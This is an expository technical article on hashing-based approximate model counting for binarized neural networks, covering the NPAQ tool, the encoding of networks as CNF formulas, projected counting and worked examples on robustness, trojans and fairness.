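# Hashing-based approximate model counting for binarized neural networks

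## What does it mean to count a network's violating inputs?

Approximate model counting for binarized neural networks estimates how many of a network's possible inputs violate a stated requirement. It combines neural network verification, which tries to prove what a trained network will and won't do, with model counting, a branch of computer science that counts the ways to make a logical formula true. The two can be combined because binarized networks are simple enough to translate exactly into logical formulas.

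A neural network is a function made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds the products and turns the sum into an output, called its activation, for the next layer. The weights and activations are 32-bit or 64-bit numbers in an ordinary network, but in a binarized neural network (BNN) each takes one of two values, usually −1 and +1. Engineers put BNNs on small embedded devices because single bits take little memory and a processor handles them quickly.

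### Whether, and how many

Take a BNN that reads a handwritten digit from an image of 100 black-or-white pixels. A reasonable requirement is that flipping one or two pixels of some particular image should not change the digit. There are 5,051 images within two flips of the original: the image itself, 100 images with one flip and 4,950 with two. If the network gives one of them a wrong digit, that image violates the requirement. (The usual name for it is an adversarial example.)

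Most verification tools determine whether any violating input exists, and return either such an input or a proof that there is none. Counting determines how many of the 5,051 images violate the requirement. The count also shows whether a violating input exists, but if we know only that one exists, the count could be anything from 1 to 5,051.

The case for counting is that trained networks can be expected to have some violating inputs. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is unsurprising because training is a random process. It also cites work that traces adversarial examples to a classifier's ordinary error rate, and notes that designers usually claim only that a system behaves well with high probability. If nearly every network fails the yes-or-no test, the test does little to tell a good network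 from a poor one. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) makes the stronger claim that, for robustness around a single image, an adversarial input "almost surely exists". Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) repeat the 2019 argument almost unchanged, but this is not quite independent support because Kuldeep Meel is an author of both papers.

The argument seems right for image classifiers, but it is weaker where a requirement has to hold without exception. Baluta and colleagues list aircraft collision avoidance among the uses of neural networks. An engineer there would presumably want a proof that no input makes the controller steer into traffic, and a count helps only after that proof has failed.

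### Formulas and their solutions

The first step in counting violating inputs with tools from logic is to write "this input violates the requirement" as a propositional formula, which joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Most solvers take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an "and" of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of variables or negated variables. A solution is an assignment of true or false to the variables that makes the formula true, and the model count is the number of solutions.

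*Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives the example (p or not q) and (q or not p). This formula is true only when p and q are both true or both false, so its model count is 2. A model counter would return 2, while a SAT solver, which finds a solution or proves that none exists, would stop at the first solution and report that the formula is satisfiable.

For neural networks, Baluta and colleagues build the formula from two parts and call the result a specification. With input bits x, output y and a network f, it reads

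φ(x, y) = (y = f(x)) and P(x, y).

The part y = f(x) holds only when y is the network's output for x. P is whatever condition on inputs and outputs the analyst wants to count, for instance "x differs from the original image in at most two pixels, and y is a different digit". A solution of φ is an input together with its output. Each input has only one output, so each violating input contributes exactly one solution.

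Calling P a property can mislead, because P may describe either a bad event or a good one. In the robustness example, P describes the bad event, so a high count is undesirable. In one of the fairness examples, P holds when two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute receive the same prediction, so a high count is desirable. A specification can also cover several networks at once, for example to count the inputs on which two networks disagree.

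A network with n input bits has 2^n possible inputs. Dividing the number of violating inputs by 2^n gives the probability that an input violates the requirement when every input is equally likely. The report returns later to whether real inputs are close to equally likely. When P confines the inputs to a small region, dividing by the size of that region is more informative. For example, thirty violating images are about 0.6 per cent of a region of 5,051 images but a negligible fraction of all 2^100 images.

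### Why one-bit networks fit logic exactly

When weights and inputs are all −1 or +1, every product in a unit's sum is also −1 or +1, so the sum depends only on how many inputs agree in sign with their weights. If we treat +1 as true and −1 as false, the unit outputs true when at least k of its n inputs are true, with each input negated if its weight is −1. This condition is a statement in propositional logic, and a network consists of layers of such conditions, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training also leaves real-valued constants in a BNN, but they only shift k, as the next section explains.

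This translation is exact. For a BNN, the formula and the running program compute the same function on the same finite set of inputs. Mathematicians usually describe an ordinary network as computing with real numbers, but the computer running it rounds, so a proof about the real-number version may not hold for the rounded one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite results showing that a network can lose properties when engineers reduce its numbers to a few bits, and they warn that verifiers designed for real-valued networks can raise false alarms and miss real violations on such a network. Yang and colleagues say they work on BNNs partly because this avoids floating-point problems.

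### A network with three inputs

The 2019 paper gives a toy network small enough to count by hand. It has three input bits, x1, x2 and x3, five hidden units and one output bit, y. Each hidden unit fires, meaning it outputs 1, under an "at least k" condition. In these conditions, "not x2" is 1 when x2 is 0, and 0 when x2 is 1.

| Unit | Fires when |
|---|---|
| v1 | x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 |
| v2 | x1 + not x2 + x3 ≥ 1 |
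| v3 | not x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1 |
| v4 | x1 + x2 + not x3 ≥ 1 |
| v5 | not x1 + not x2 + x3 ≥ 1 |
| output y | v1 + v2 + v3 + v4 + v5 ≥ 5 |

The output is 1 only when all five hidden units fire. Unit v1 fires only for inputs with at least two ones, which are 011, 101, 110 and 111 (the digits give x1, x2 and x3 in order). Unit v5 does not fire for 110, because not x1, not x2 and x3 are all 0. All five units fire for the other three, so the network outputs 1 for 011, 101 and 111 and 0 for the remaining five inputs.

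The paper gives two versions of the condition for v5, and only the one above matches its truth table. The other, not x1 + x2 + not x3 ≥ 1, would make the output 0 for 101 and 1 for 110.

Now suppose that an attacker wants to plant a trojan in this network, a hidden behaviour that some pattern in the input sets off. Here the pattern, or trigger, is x3 = 1, and the attacker wants inputs with the trigger to produce output 0. The paper considers two altered networks. In f1 the attacker sets all nine weights leading into v2, v3 and v4 to zero, so that those three units always fire. In f2 the attacker sets a single weight to zero, the one from x2 to v1, which changes the condition for v1 to x1 + x3 ≥ 2. (A weight of zero is strictly speaking not allowed in a one-bit network. The example bends the definition here, and the counting doesn't suffer from it.)

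| x1 x2 x3 | f | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The specification to count is "x3 = 1 and y = 0". Four inputs carry the trigger: 001, 011, 101 and 111. Of these, the original network f outputs 0 only for 001, so its count is 1. The altered network f2, which has one changed weight, outputs 0 for 001 and 011. Its count is therefore 2, and the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's desired output rises from a quarter to a half. The nine changed weights in f1 have no effect, so its count is still 1.

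A SAT solver cannot distinguish these cases if it checks only whether each network has a violating input. All three networks have one, and the solver could return the same input, 001, each time. Checking whether two networks ever disagree would be more informative. The solver would find no input on which f and f1 disagree, which proves them equivalent, and it would find that f and f2 disagree only on 011.

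With so few inputs, the specifications are also short enough to read off the truth table. The function f outputs 1 exactly when x3 and (x1 or x2) holds, so the triggered inputs with output 0 are the solutions of "x3 and not x1 and not x2", and there is only one. For f2 the formula is "x3 and not x1", which has two solutions because x2 can take either value. Real networks have too many inputs for this method. The table for 100 pixels would have 2^100 rows, roughly 10^30, so a practical translation has to work from the weights, unit by unit.

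### Why the tools estimate

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that deciding whether a network has any violating input is already NP-complete when each number has a fixed, finite number of bits. Checking a proposed violating input is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Exact counting is #P-hard (read "sharp-P hard"), which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any CNF formula. Baluta and colleagues proved this for BNNs by turning formulas into networks, as the toy network illustrates. Its units v2 to v5 each fire when at least one of three variables or negated variables is true, so each of them is a clause, and its output unit is an "and". A network with one such hidden unit for every clause of a formula outputs 1 exactly on the formula's solutions, so a fast exact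 counter for BNNs would also be a fast exact counter for all formulas. Computer scientists widely believe that no such counter exists. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. Zhang, Ge and Ma note that counting stays intractable even for formulas without negated variables, which can be satisfied by setting every variable to true. Measuring the volume of a real-valued network's violating inputs is #P-hard too, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to networks with memory.

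The tools therefore estimate the count, but estimation is also hard in the worst case. Baluta and colleagues observe that their proof rules out any general polynomial-time randomized scheme for approximating the count to arbitrary precision, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most theorists doubt. A hashing-based counter repeatedly calls a SAT solver on randomly constrained versions of the formula and scales up the number of solutions it finds. This is workable because SAT solvers are often fast in practice, though they have no good worst-case guarantee either.

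Teodora Baluta, Shiqi Shen, Shweta Shinde, Kuldeep Meel and Prateek Saxena built this into a tool called NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier). An analyst supplies a trained BNN and a property. NPAQ encodes both as a CNF formula, passes it to the counter ApproxMC and returns an estimate that lies within a chosen factor of the true count with a chosen probability. The project page, *Quantitative Verification for BNNs*, describes the aim as finding how often a property holds, whereas classic verification checks whether it always holds.

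The NPAQ paper presents the framework as the first to give such guarantees for counts over neural networks, and NPAQ can fairly be called the first general tool of this kind for BNNs. In July 2019, *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) also ran an approximate counter on a trained model's formula, but only to check the output of ANCHOR, a program that explains single predictions. It encoded the model together with an explanation and estimated how many solutions supported the explanation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues later listed that paper beside NPAQ among the counting methods for BNNs. NPAQ added a way to pose an open-ended range of counting questions about a network, along with a proof that the encoding leaves the number of violating inputs unchanged.

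## How does a binarized network become a logical formula?

The translation handles one unit at a time, finding the k in each unit's condition that at least k literals are true. A literal is a variable or its negation, and an input is negated when its weight is −1. Training has finished, so the unit's constants are fixed and determine k, and the only variables are the network's input bits and the outputs of its units.

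Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues introduced the method in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) to search for adversarial inputs with a SAT solver. They present their encoding as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network, though they note that Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently proposed another SAT encoding of BNNs. NPAQ differs only in the last step, which converts the "at least k" conditions into clauses.

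### From a unit to "at least k"

The weighted sum of a BNN unit's inputs is a whole number, S, to which the unit adds a bias b. Next comes batch normalisation, a rescaling that makes training more stable. The unit subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale α and adds a shift γ. Finally it outputs +1 if the result is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. The constants b, μ, σ, α and γ are real numbers. The unit therefore outputs +1 exactly when

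α (S + b − μ) / σ + γ ≥ 0.

The standard deviation is positive. If α is positive too, we can move all the constants to the right without changing the direction of the inequality:

S ≥ t, where t = μ − b − γσ/α.

Baluta and colleagues work through this calculation for v1, the first hidden unit of the three-input toy network. Its weights are all +1, and its constants are b = −2.0, μ = −0.37, σ = 1.0, α = 0.8 and γ = 2.0. So t = −0.37 + 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.87, and the unit fires when x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ −0.87, where each input is −1 or +1.

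To get true-or-false variables, the encoder replaces each input x with 2x − 1, where the new x is 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition becomes 2(x1 + x2 + x3) − 3 ≥ −0.87, or x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1.065. The left side is now the number of true variables, which is an integer, so the encoder rounds 1.065 up to 2. This gives x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2, the condition in the toy network's table.

Rounding loses nothing here, because a whole number that is at least 1.065 is also at least 2. Most of the precision in a unit's constants has no effect. With three inputs, S can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so every t above −1 and up to 1 gives the same unit. Changing the shift γ from 2.0 to any value from 0.504 to just under 2.104 would leave the formula unchanged. A program that does batch normalisation in floating-point arithmetic could still give a different result from the formula if t fell within a rounding error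 of a possible value of S. That should be rare, and an engineer can rule it out by storing k on the device and comparing against it directly.

Negative weights change the literals but not the rule for k. Let p be the number of inputs that agree in sign with their weights. Each of these adds 1 to S and each of the other n − p subtracts 1, so S = 2p − n. The condition S ≥ t therefore means p ≥ (n + t)/2, and the encoder rounds (n + t)/2 up to get k. Narodytska and colleagues give an example with two inputs, weights +1 and −1, and constants that make t about −1.27. Then (2 − 1.27)/2 is about 0.37, so k is 1 and the unit reduces to "x1 or not x2".

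If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the unit fires when S ≤ t. Suppose v1 had α = −0.8 and γ = −2.0. The threshold t would still be −0.87, but the unit would fire when S is −1 or −3, that is, when at least two of the three inputs are false. The encoder would write not x1 + not x2 + not x3 ≥ 2. A negative scale therefore also gives an "at least k" condition, but over the opposite literals.

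Baluta and colleagues give the rule only for a positive scale. Narodytska and colleagues say to round t down when α is negative and then use the same pair of inequalities as for positive α. Rounding down is right, but they leave implicit that the inequalities must also change direction. Following the instruction literally would encode the modified v1 as S ≥ −1, which is wrong for five of its eight inputs. When α is 0, the unit's output does not depend on its inputs and is +1 if γ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

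Each unit's output variable is an input literal for the next layer. Joining all these equivalences with "and" gives a single formula covering every layer except the last.

### The output layer

The last layer computes a score for each of s classes by taking a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and adding a bias, with no batch normalisation or sign step. The network outputs the class with the highest score (the "argmax"). Variables in a propositional formula can only be true or false, so the encoder adds a variable ord_ij for each pair of classes, which is true exactly when class i scores at least as high as class j.

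Each comparison between two class scores is also a cardinality constraint. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the hidden units that have the same weight in both classes, leaving only those whose weights differ. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, class 1 has weights (+1, −1) and bias −0.5, while class 2 has weights (−1, +1) and bias 0.2. Class 1 scores at least as high as class 2 when 2x1 − 2x2 ≥ 0.7, with x1 and x2 equal to −1 or +1. The left side can only be −4, 0 or 4, so x1 must be +1 and x2 must be −1. The constraint therefore requires both literals, x1 and "not x2", to be true.

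The network outputs class i when ord_ij is true for every class j, and this condition defines the output bit y_i. (The general formula in the 2017 paper sums the comparisons over the wrong index, which would pick the class with the lowest score, but its worked example sums them correctly.) Ten classes need 90 comparisons, excluding those of a class with itself. Narodytska and colleagues point out that checking robustness doesn't require the full ranking, only whether the correct class scores highest, which takes nine comparisons.

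Two classes can tie only if their biases differ by an even whole number. This is unlikely with real-valued biases but always true in a network without biases. Narodytska and colleagues assume that ties don't occur. If one did, their constraints would require two labels at once, so no assignment could satisfy them and the formula would exclude the tied input. NPAQ has a separate output bit for each class, so its rules would turn on both bits, whereas a running network outputs only one class. For a network without biases, the encoder should include an explicit tie-breaking rule.

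### From "at least k" to clauses

The inequalities could instead be passed to an integer programming solver, which handles linear conditions on whole numbers directly. Narodytska and colleagues compared this approach with a SAT solver working on clauses, using 200 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and changes of at most 1 to each pixel's brightness. The integer programming solver settled 130 of the images, and the SAT solver settled 180. In any case, the approximate counter that NPAQ uses takes clauses as input.

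The constraint "at least k of n literals are true" can be written directly as clauses, without new variables. It holds exactly when every group of n − k + 1 literals contains a true one, so the encoding has one clause for each such group. For example, "at least 2 of x1, x2, x3" becomes (x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3) and (x2 or x3). For "at least 50 of 100", this encoding needs about 10^29 clauses.

NPAQ sorts the literals instead. It does this with comparators, each of which takes two bits a and b and outputs "a or b" followed by "a and b". If exactly one of the bits is true, the true bit comes first. Comparators can be arranged to move all the true bits in a list to the front. At least k bits are true exactly when the k-th bit of the sorted list is true.

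For v1, three comparators do the job:

1. Compare x1 and x2. This gives p1 = (x1 or x2) and p2 = (x1 and x2).
2. Compare p2 and x3. This gives q1 = (p2 or x3) and q2 = (p2 and x3).
3. Compare p1 and q1. This gives r1 = (p1 or q1) and r2 = (p1 and q1).

The sorted list is r1, r2, q2. For the input 011, p1 is true and p2 is false, then q1 is true and q2 is false, and then r1 and r2 are both true. The list is 1, 1, 0, and v1 fires because the second bit is true. For 001, the same steps give 1, 0, 0, so v1 does not fire.

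Since k is 2, the encoder needs only r2 and can leave out q2 and r1. A cardinality network is a sorting circuit trimmed this way to produce only the first k bits of the sorted list. Baluta and colleagues use a version based on merge sort, which sorts short lists and then merges them.

Every intermediate result, such as p1 or q1, becomes an auxiliary variable. Each "or" or "and" gate takes three short clauses, which relate its output to its two inputs. The four gates needed for v1 therefore take 12 clauses, compared with 6 for the direct method (three for the case where v1 is true and three for the case where it is false). Sorting uses fewer clauses only for wide layers. The auxiliary variables could also distort a count of solutions, so the counter has to count over the input bits alone, as the next section explains.

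Other encodings of the same constraint differ mainly in how they keep count. In the sizes below, O(n) means at most a fixed multiple of n.

| Encoding | Method | Size for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality network | sorts the bits and reads the k-th | O(n log² k) |
| Sequential counter | keeps a running total, with one variable for each value up to k | O(nk) |
| Adder | adds the bits as a binary number and compares it with k | O(n) |
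| Decision diagram | follows a graph whose nodes record the total so far | O(n²) |

Narodytska and colleagues used sequential counters, in which a variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens when r(i−1, j) is true, or when both r(i−1, j−1) and the i-th literal are true. The encoding is easy to follow, but a unit with 100 inputs and k = 50 needs around 5,000 such variables.

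NPAQ doesn't use the adder, even though it is the smallest encoding in the table. The usual objection to adders is that a SAT solver can deduce little from one when only some of its inputs have values. Baluta and colleagues don't discuss this. They prove that cardinality networks preserve the count and say that they "strongly suspect" the same of adders and decision diagrams.

### How large the formula gets

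Baluta and colleagues encode a unit with n inputs in O(n log² c) clauses and variables. A layer of m such units takes O(mn). The output layer takes O(s²n), because it has about s² comparisons over n hidden outputs. They conclude that the formula is linear in the size of the network, since a layer with m units and n inputs has mn weights.

Simplifying n log² c to n assumes that c is a constant. The paper describes c as the largest value that the network's parameters can take, but in the cardinality network c is the threshold k, which usually grows with the width of the layer. A unit that fires for about half of its possible inputs has t near 0 and therefore k near n/2, so the size of its encoding is closer to n log² n. The difference is modest in practice, since going from 100 inputs to 1,000 multiplies the log² k factor by about 2.5. For NPAQ's networks, whose hidden layers have 20 to 200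 units, "linear" is a fair description if it means "nearly linear".

The fixed multiple between network size and formula size matters more. The largest formulas that NPAQ handled had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, though the largest network in the study had only 400 hidden units and 51,410 parameters, which is tens of variables per parameter. Yang and colleagues also warn that a few hundred neurons can easily lead to millions of variables and clauses.

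Nearly all of NPAQ's running time went into counting. Encoding a network as a formula took at most about a minute, while each count had a 24-hour limit. Later work has therefore tried to shrink the solver's input. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, and later Yang and colleagues keep each "at least k" condition whole and extend the solver to handle it directly. A later section on network size covers this approach.

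### Writing down what to count

The clauses so far cover only the network, so the encoder still has to add the condition P. The documentation page for the tool's code, *NPAQ* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019), describes commands for three kinds of question: robustness around an image, the success of a trojan, and fairness.

**Robustness.** Let x_b be the original image and y_b its label. The condition is

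(number of pixels j where x[j] differs from x_b[j]) ≤ k, and y ≠ y_b,

where k is now the number of flips allowed. The original image is fixed, so "pixel j differs" is simply the literal x[j] or its negation, depending on whether that pixel is black or white in the original. The distance limit is therefore a cardinality constraint, and the encoder can treat it in the same way as a unit. For two flips in 100 pixels, it requires at least 98 pixels to match. The formula is the negation of robustness: the network is robust around x_b exactly when the formula has no solutions.

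The meaning of a count depends on two details, the label y_b and the distance. The label could be either the correct digit or the network's own answer for the original image. Baluta and colleagues speak of inputs that the network misclassifies, which suggests the correct digit, but they also define an adversarial example as an input that the network classifies differently after a small change. If y_b is the correct digit and the network already gets the original image wrong, the original is itself a violation, and probably so are most of its neighbours. As for the distance, the paper's formula has "at most k" flips, but its reported percentages for three, four and five flips only make sense for images with exactly that many. For three flips, there are 161,700 such images.

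NPAQ also measures distance differently from the paper it builds on. Narodytska and colleagues let every pixel's brightness change by a small whole number and add clauses to keep each pixel within its valid range. Baluta and colleagues shrink the MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 10 × 10 pixels and make each pixel black or white. A small change then means flipping a few pixels, so NPAQ's counts don't apply to the faint, image-wide changes studied in much of the research on adversarial examples.

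**Trojans.** Let M be the set of pixels that the trigger covers, and t[j] the trigger's value at pixel j. The condition is

x[j] = t[j] for every j in M, and y = the attacker's target label.

Each trigger pixel adds a clause with a single literal. The trigger fixes four pixels in the 10 × 10 images, which leaves 2^96 possible inputs. The count also includes triggered inputs that would have received the target label without the attack, as happened with one input of the unaltered toy network. To isolate the effect of the attack, an analyst would have to count the solutions of the same formula for a clean network and compare the two counts.

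**Fairness.** This specification needs two copies of the network, which roughly doubles the formula. The copies read two records, x1 and x2, with outputs y1 and y2. The condition for unequal treatment is

x1 has the value s1 and x2 has the value s2 in the sensitive feature, all other features are equal, and y1 ≠ y2.

For a network that predicts whether someone's income is high or low, s1 and s2 could be "female" and "male". The first record determines the second, so each solution corresponds to one setting of the non-sensitive features. Baluta and colleagues count three kinds of pairs: those with equal outputs, those where only the first record gets "high", and those where only the second does. The last two kinds are the violations, and counting them separately shows the direction of the bias. Every pair is of exactly one kind, so the true counts must add up to the total number of pairs,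 which gives an easy check on the estimates.

P can also exclude inputs that make no sense. For the income records, NPAQ turns 14 attributes into 66 bits. Race has five categories and takes three bits, which can represent eight values, so three of the values match no category. Clauses in P rule these out so that the count doesn't include invalid records.

Narodytska and colleagues use the same copying trick to write a formula for universal perturbations, meaning a single change that fools the network on many images. The formula has one copy of the network per image, makes every copy share the same change, and adds a cardinality constraint that at least a chosen fraction of the copies give a wrong label. Their solver would look for one such change. Counting the solutions over the bits of the change would give the number of changes that work, but the formula grows with every image in the set.

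## How do the extra variables of the encoding stay out of the count?

NPAQ's largest formulas have millions of variables, but only about a hundred are input bits of the network. The rest are auxiliary variables. The formula's model count can be larger than the number of violating inputs, because several solutions may share the same input and differ only in their auxiliary variables.

### One comparator, two solutions

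The extra variables don't matter when a SAT solver checks whether any violating input exists. The encoding then only has to be equisatisfiable with the original formula, meaning that it has a solution exactly when the original does. But equisatisfiable formulas can have very different numbers of solutions. For example, "x1 and x3" and "x1 or x3" are equisatisfiable because both have solutions, but the first has one solution and the second has three.

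Baluta and colleagues use the smallest constraint in their toy example, x1 + x3 ≥ 2, to show how an encoding can go wrong. This constraint is the condition for v1 in the altered network f2. A single comparator encodes it, with outputs y1 for "x1 or x3" and y2 for "x1 and x3", and the constraint holds when y2 is true. Only x1 = x3 = 1 satisfies the constraint, but the encoded formula has two solutions, one with y1 true and one with y1 false.

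It may seem odd that y1 can be false when x1 and x3 are both true. Six clauses would fix both outputs completely, but a constraint that simply has to hold needs only three of them:

- not y1 or x1 or x3
- not y2 or x1
- not y2 or x3

These clauses stop an output from being true when the inputs don't justify it, but they never force an output to be true. Once the formula requires y2, both x1 and x3 must be true, and then all three clauses hold whatever the value of y1. (The 12 clauses for v1 in the previous section were the full version, which fixes the output of every gate.)

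The overcount varies, so an analyst cannot divide it out as a constant factor. For example, the same shortcut can encode the three comparators of v1 in the original network, x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2, without the unneeded outputs q2 and r1. Requiring r2 to be true then forces p1 and q1 to be true, so p2 is the only auxiliary variable that can vary.

| Input | Possible values of p2 | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
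| 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 or 1 | 2 |

Four inputs satisfy the constraint, but the formula has five solutions because the input 111 appears in two of them. In a larger circuit, an input that leaves m auxiliary variables free to vary independently contributes 2^m solutions. With 20 such variables, one image would be counted about a million times.

### Counting over the input bits alone

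Projected counting keeps the extra variables out of the count. The analyst names some of the formula's variables as the projection set, and the counter returns the number of different assignments to those variables that occur in solutions. Both solutions of the comparator formula have x1 = x3 = 1, so its projected count over x1 and x3 is 1. The five solutions for v1 contain four different inputs, so the projected count over the inputs is 4.

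A counter that lists solutions one by one can keep the extra variables out of the count by blocking only the input values of each solution it finds. After it finds x1 = 1, x3 = 1, y1 = 0, it adds the clause (not x1 or not x3), which rules out this input pair for either value of y1. If the clause also included y1, the solver would go on to find the solution with the same inputs and y1 = 1, and the counter would count the input pair twice.

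Projected counting is well studied, and *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) records a separate track for it in each of the three years. In general it is harder than ordinary counting. Soos and Meel (2021), in *Arjun*, class it as #NP-complete, whereas ordinary counting is #P-complete. It is harder because checking whether one assignment to the projection set counts may require a search for suitable values of the other variables. BNN specifications of the kind that NPAQ handles don't need this search, because a program can run the network on the input and check the condition P directly.

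### When an encoding preserves the projected count

Projection gives the right number only if the encoded formula matches the original in the right way. Baluta and colleagues call the relation they need equi-witnessability. Let φ be the original formula, and let ψ be an encoding that uses the variables of φ and some auxiliary ones. Then φ is equi-witnessable to ψ if two conditions hold:

(a) For every solution of φ, some choice of values for the auxiliary variables extends it to a solution of ψ.

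(b) Dropping the auxiliary variables from any solution of ψ leaves a solution of φ.

Condition (a) prevents the projected count from being too low, and condition (b) prevents it from being too high. Together they make the solutions of φ the same set as the projected solutions of ψ, so the two counts are equal, which is the paper's first lemma. The comparator formula meets both conditions, since (a) requires at least one choice of auxiliary values and having two is allowed. The formula "x1 or x3" does not correctly encode "x1 and x3", because its solution x1 = 1, x3 = 0 violates (b).

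An encoder builds the formula in parts, one for each unit and some for the property, and joins them with "and". A second lemma shows that the joined formula is still a faithful encoding. Suppose φ1 is equi-witnessable to ψ1, and φ2 to ψ2, and take an assignment that solves both φ1 and φ2. By condition (a), some auxiliary values make ψ1 true and some make ψ2 true. If ψ1 and ψ2 share no auxiliary variables, these values cannot conflict, and together they solve the joined formula. Condition (b) holds even if the parts share auxiliary variables, because any solution of the joined formula solves each part. Sharing one by mistake can therefore make the projected count too low, but not too high.

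In the toy network f, giving two extra variables the same name can make the trojan count wrong. Unit v4 fires when x1 + x2 + not x3 ≥ 1, and v3 fires when not x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1. Suppose the encoder introduces a = (x1 or x2) and b = (x2 or x3), then writes v4 as "a or not x3" and v3 as "b or not x1". If a naming error makes a and b the same variable, the formula requires (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) to be equal. They differ for the inputs 001 and 100, so neither input appears in any solution. But 001 is the only input with the trigger x3 = 1 for which f outputs 0. The trojan count would therefore fall from 1 to 0, and a SAT solver would wrongly report that no such input exists.

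NPAQ's construction avoids this by giving each unit its own auxiliary variables. The condition that Baluta and colleagues print for the lemma is slightly too weak. It requires the two encodings to share exactly the variables that occur in φ1 or φ2, which still allows an auxiliary variable of ψ1 to be an original variable of φ2. For example, suppose φ1 is "x", encoded as "x and z" with z auxiliary, and φ2 is "not z". The original formula "x and not z" has a solution, but the encoded one has none. The proof works if no auxiliary variable of one part occurs in the other.

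The units' outputs do have to occur in several parts of the encoding, since each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as input. The proof for NPAQ therefore treats them as original variables while dealing with the sorting circuits, then handles them in a separate argument.

### The input bits fix every unit

The separate argument uses an independent support, which is a set of variables whose values fix all the others in every solution. In *Constrained Counting and Sampling*, Meel (2017) illustrates this with the formula from the first section that is true when p and q are equal. Its independent supports are p alone, q alone, and both together. Projecting onto an independent support never merges two solutions, so the projected count equals the ordinary one.

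The input bits are an independent support of the network's formula before it is converted to clauses. They determine every "at least k" condition in the first hidden layer, so two solutions with the same input bits have the same first-layer outputs. For the same reason, two solutions that agree on one layer's outputs also agree on the next layer's. Solutions with the same input bits therefore agree on the last hidden layer, then on every comparison ord_ij between class scores, and finally on the output bits. Baluta and colleagues express this by saying that if two copies of the formula have equal inputs, no solution can make them differ anywhere else.

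Sorting circuits may not follow this pattern. With the three-clause comparators, the input 111 leaves p2 free, so the input bits are no longer an independent support of the CNF formula, and an ordinary count would be wrong. With all six clauses per comparator, each gate's inputs determine its output, so the layer-by-layer argument also applies to the gates, and the ordinary and projected counts agree. NPAQ's lemma on sorting circuits covers both cases, but it establishes only that suitable auxiliary values exist when an input satisfies the constraint and that none exist when it doesn't.

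That lemma covers a constraint that must hold, but a unit's output must be true when the constraint holds and false when it fails. The three clauses above do not force y2 to be true when x1 and x3 are. If an encoder used y2 as the unit's output, the formula would also allow the output 0 for x1 = x3 = 1, and the count could include an input because of an output that the network never produces. The encoder can avoid this by writing all six clauses. It can also add a second circuit for the opposite condition, that at least n − k + 1 of the n literals are false, and apply each circuit only when the unit has the matching output. The published proof omits this step, but the two lemmas are enough to complete it as long as the circuits have separate auxiliary variables.

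### Shorter XOR constraints

Restricting the count to the input bits also makes it much faster. ApproxMC divides the solutions into cells by adding random XOR constraints, as the next section explains, and it includes each eligible variable in a constraint with probability one half. If all 3.5 million variables of NPAQ's largest formulas were eligible, an average constraint would contain 1.75 million of them. With only the input bits eligible, the average is 50 for a 100-pixel image and 33 for a 66-bit income record. Long constraints slow down the SAT solver, and Soos and Meel report that hashing-based counters spend over 99 per cent of their time inside it. The input bits are enough because any two solutions that should count separately differ in at least one of them.

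Sometimes an even smaller set is enough. In the trojan formulas, the 96 pixels outside the trigger determine the whole image. Soos and Meel therefore define an independent support relative to a projection set as a subset of that set whose values determine the rest of it in every solution. The auxiliary variables may still vary. *CSB* (2026), which describes a counter for formulas over fixed-width binary numbers, uses the same definition and notes that several preprocessing methods search for a small support. Meel's tool for finding one, MIS, shortened XOR constraints by up to two orders of magnitude.

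### Arjun, and why it was no help here

Arjun is Soos and Meel's program for finding such a support. It first looks for clauses that define one variable as a simple function of others, such as an AND of two literals or an XOR of up to five. It can remove a variable defined this way from the set, as long as the variables in its definition stay.

For the remaining variables, Arjun uses a test that goes back to the logician Alessandro Padoa. Arjun makes two copies of the formula, forces all the other variables still in the set to agree between the copies, and makes the tested variable true in one copy and false in the other. If a SAT solver finds that this is impossible, the other variables determine the tested one, and Arjun drops it. In the formula where p and q are equal, p cannot differ between the copies while q agrees, so Arjun drops p. When it then tests q, there are no other variables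 left to hold equal, so the solver finds a solution and Arjun keeps q. When a test takes too long, Arjun keeps the variable, so the resulting set may be larger than necessary but is still a correct support.

Soos and Meel tried this on 1,896 formulas from many applications, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. ApproxMC4 counted 1,209 of them alone and 1,596 after preprocessing with Arjun.

Arjun's benefit didn't carry over to BNNs. In their 2025 experiments on 960 robustness formulas, Yang and colleagues switched Arjun off because it performed poorly. They give no figures and don't say whether it was slow or found nothing to remove. Soos and Meel, who developed Arjun, co-wrote the paper, so the judgment doesn't come from a rival.

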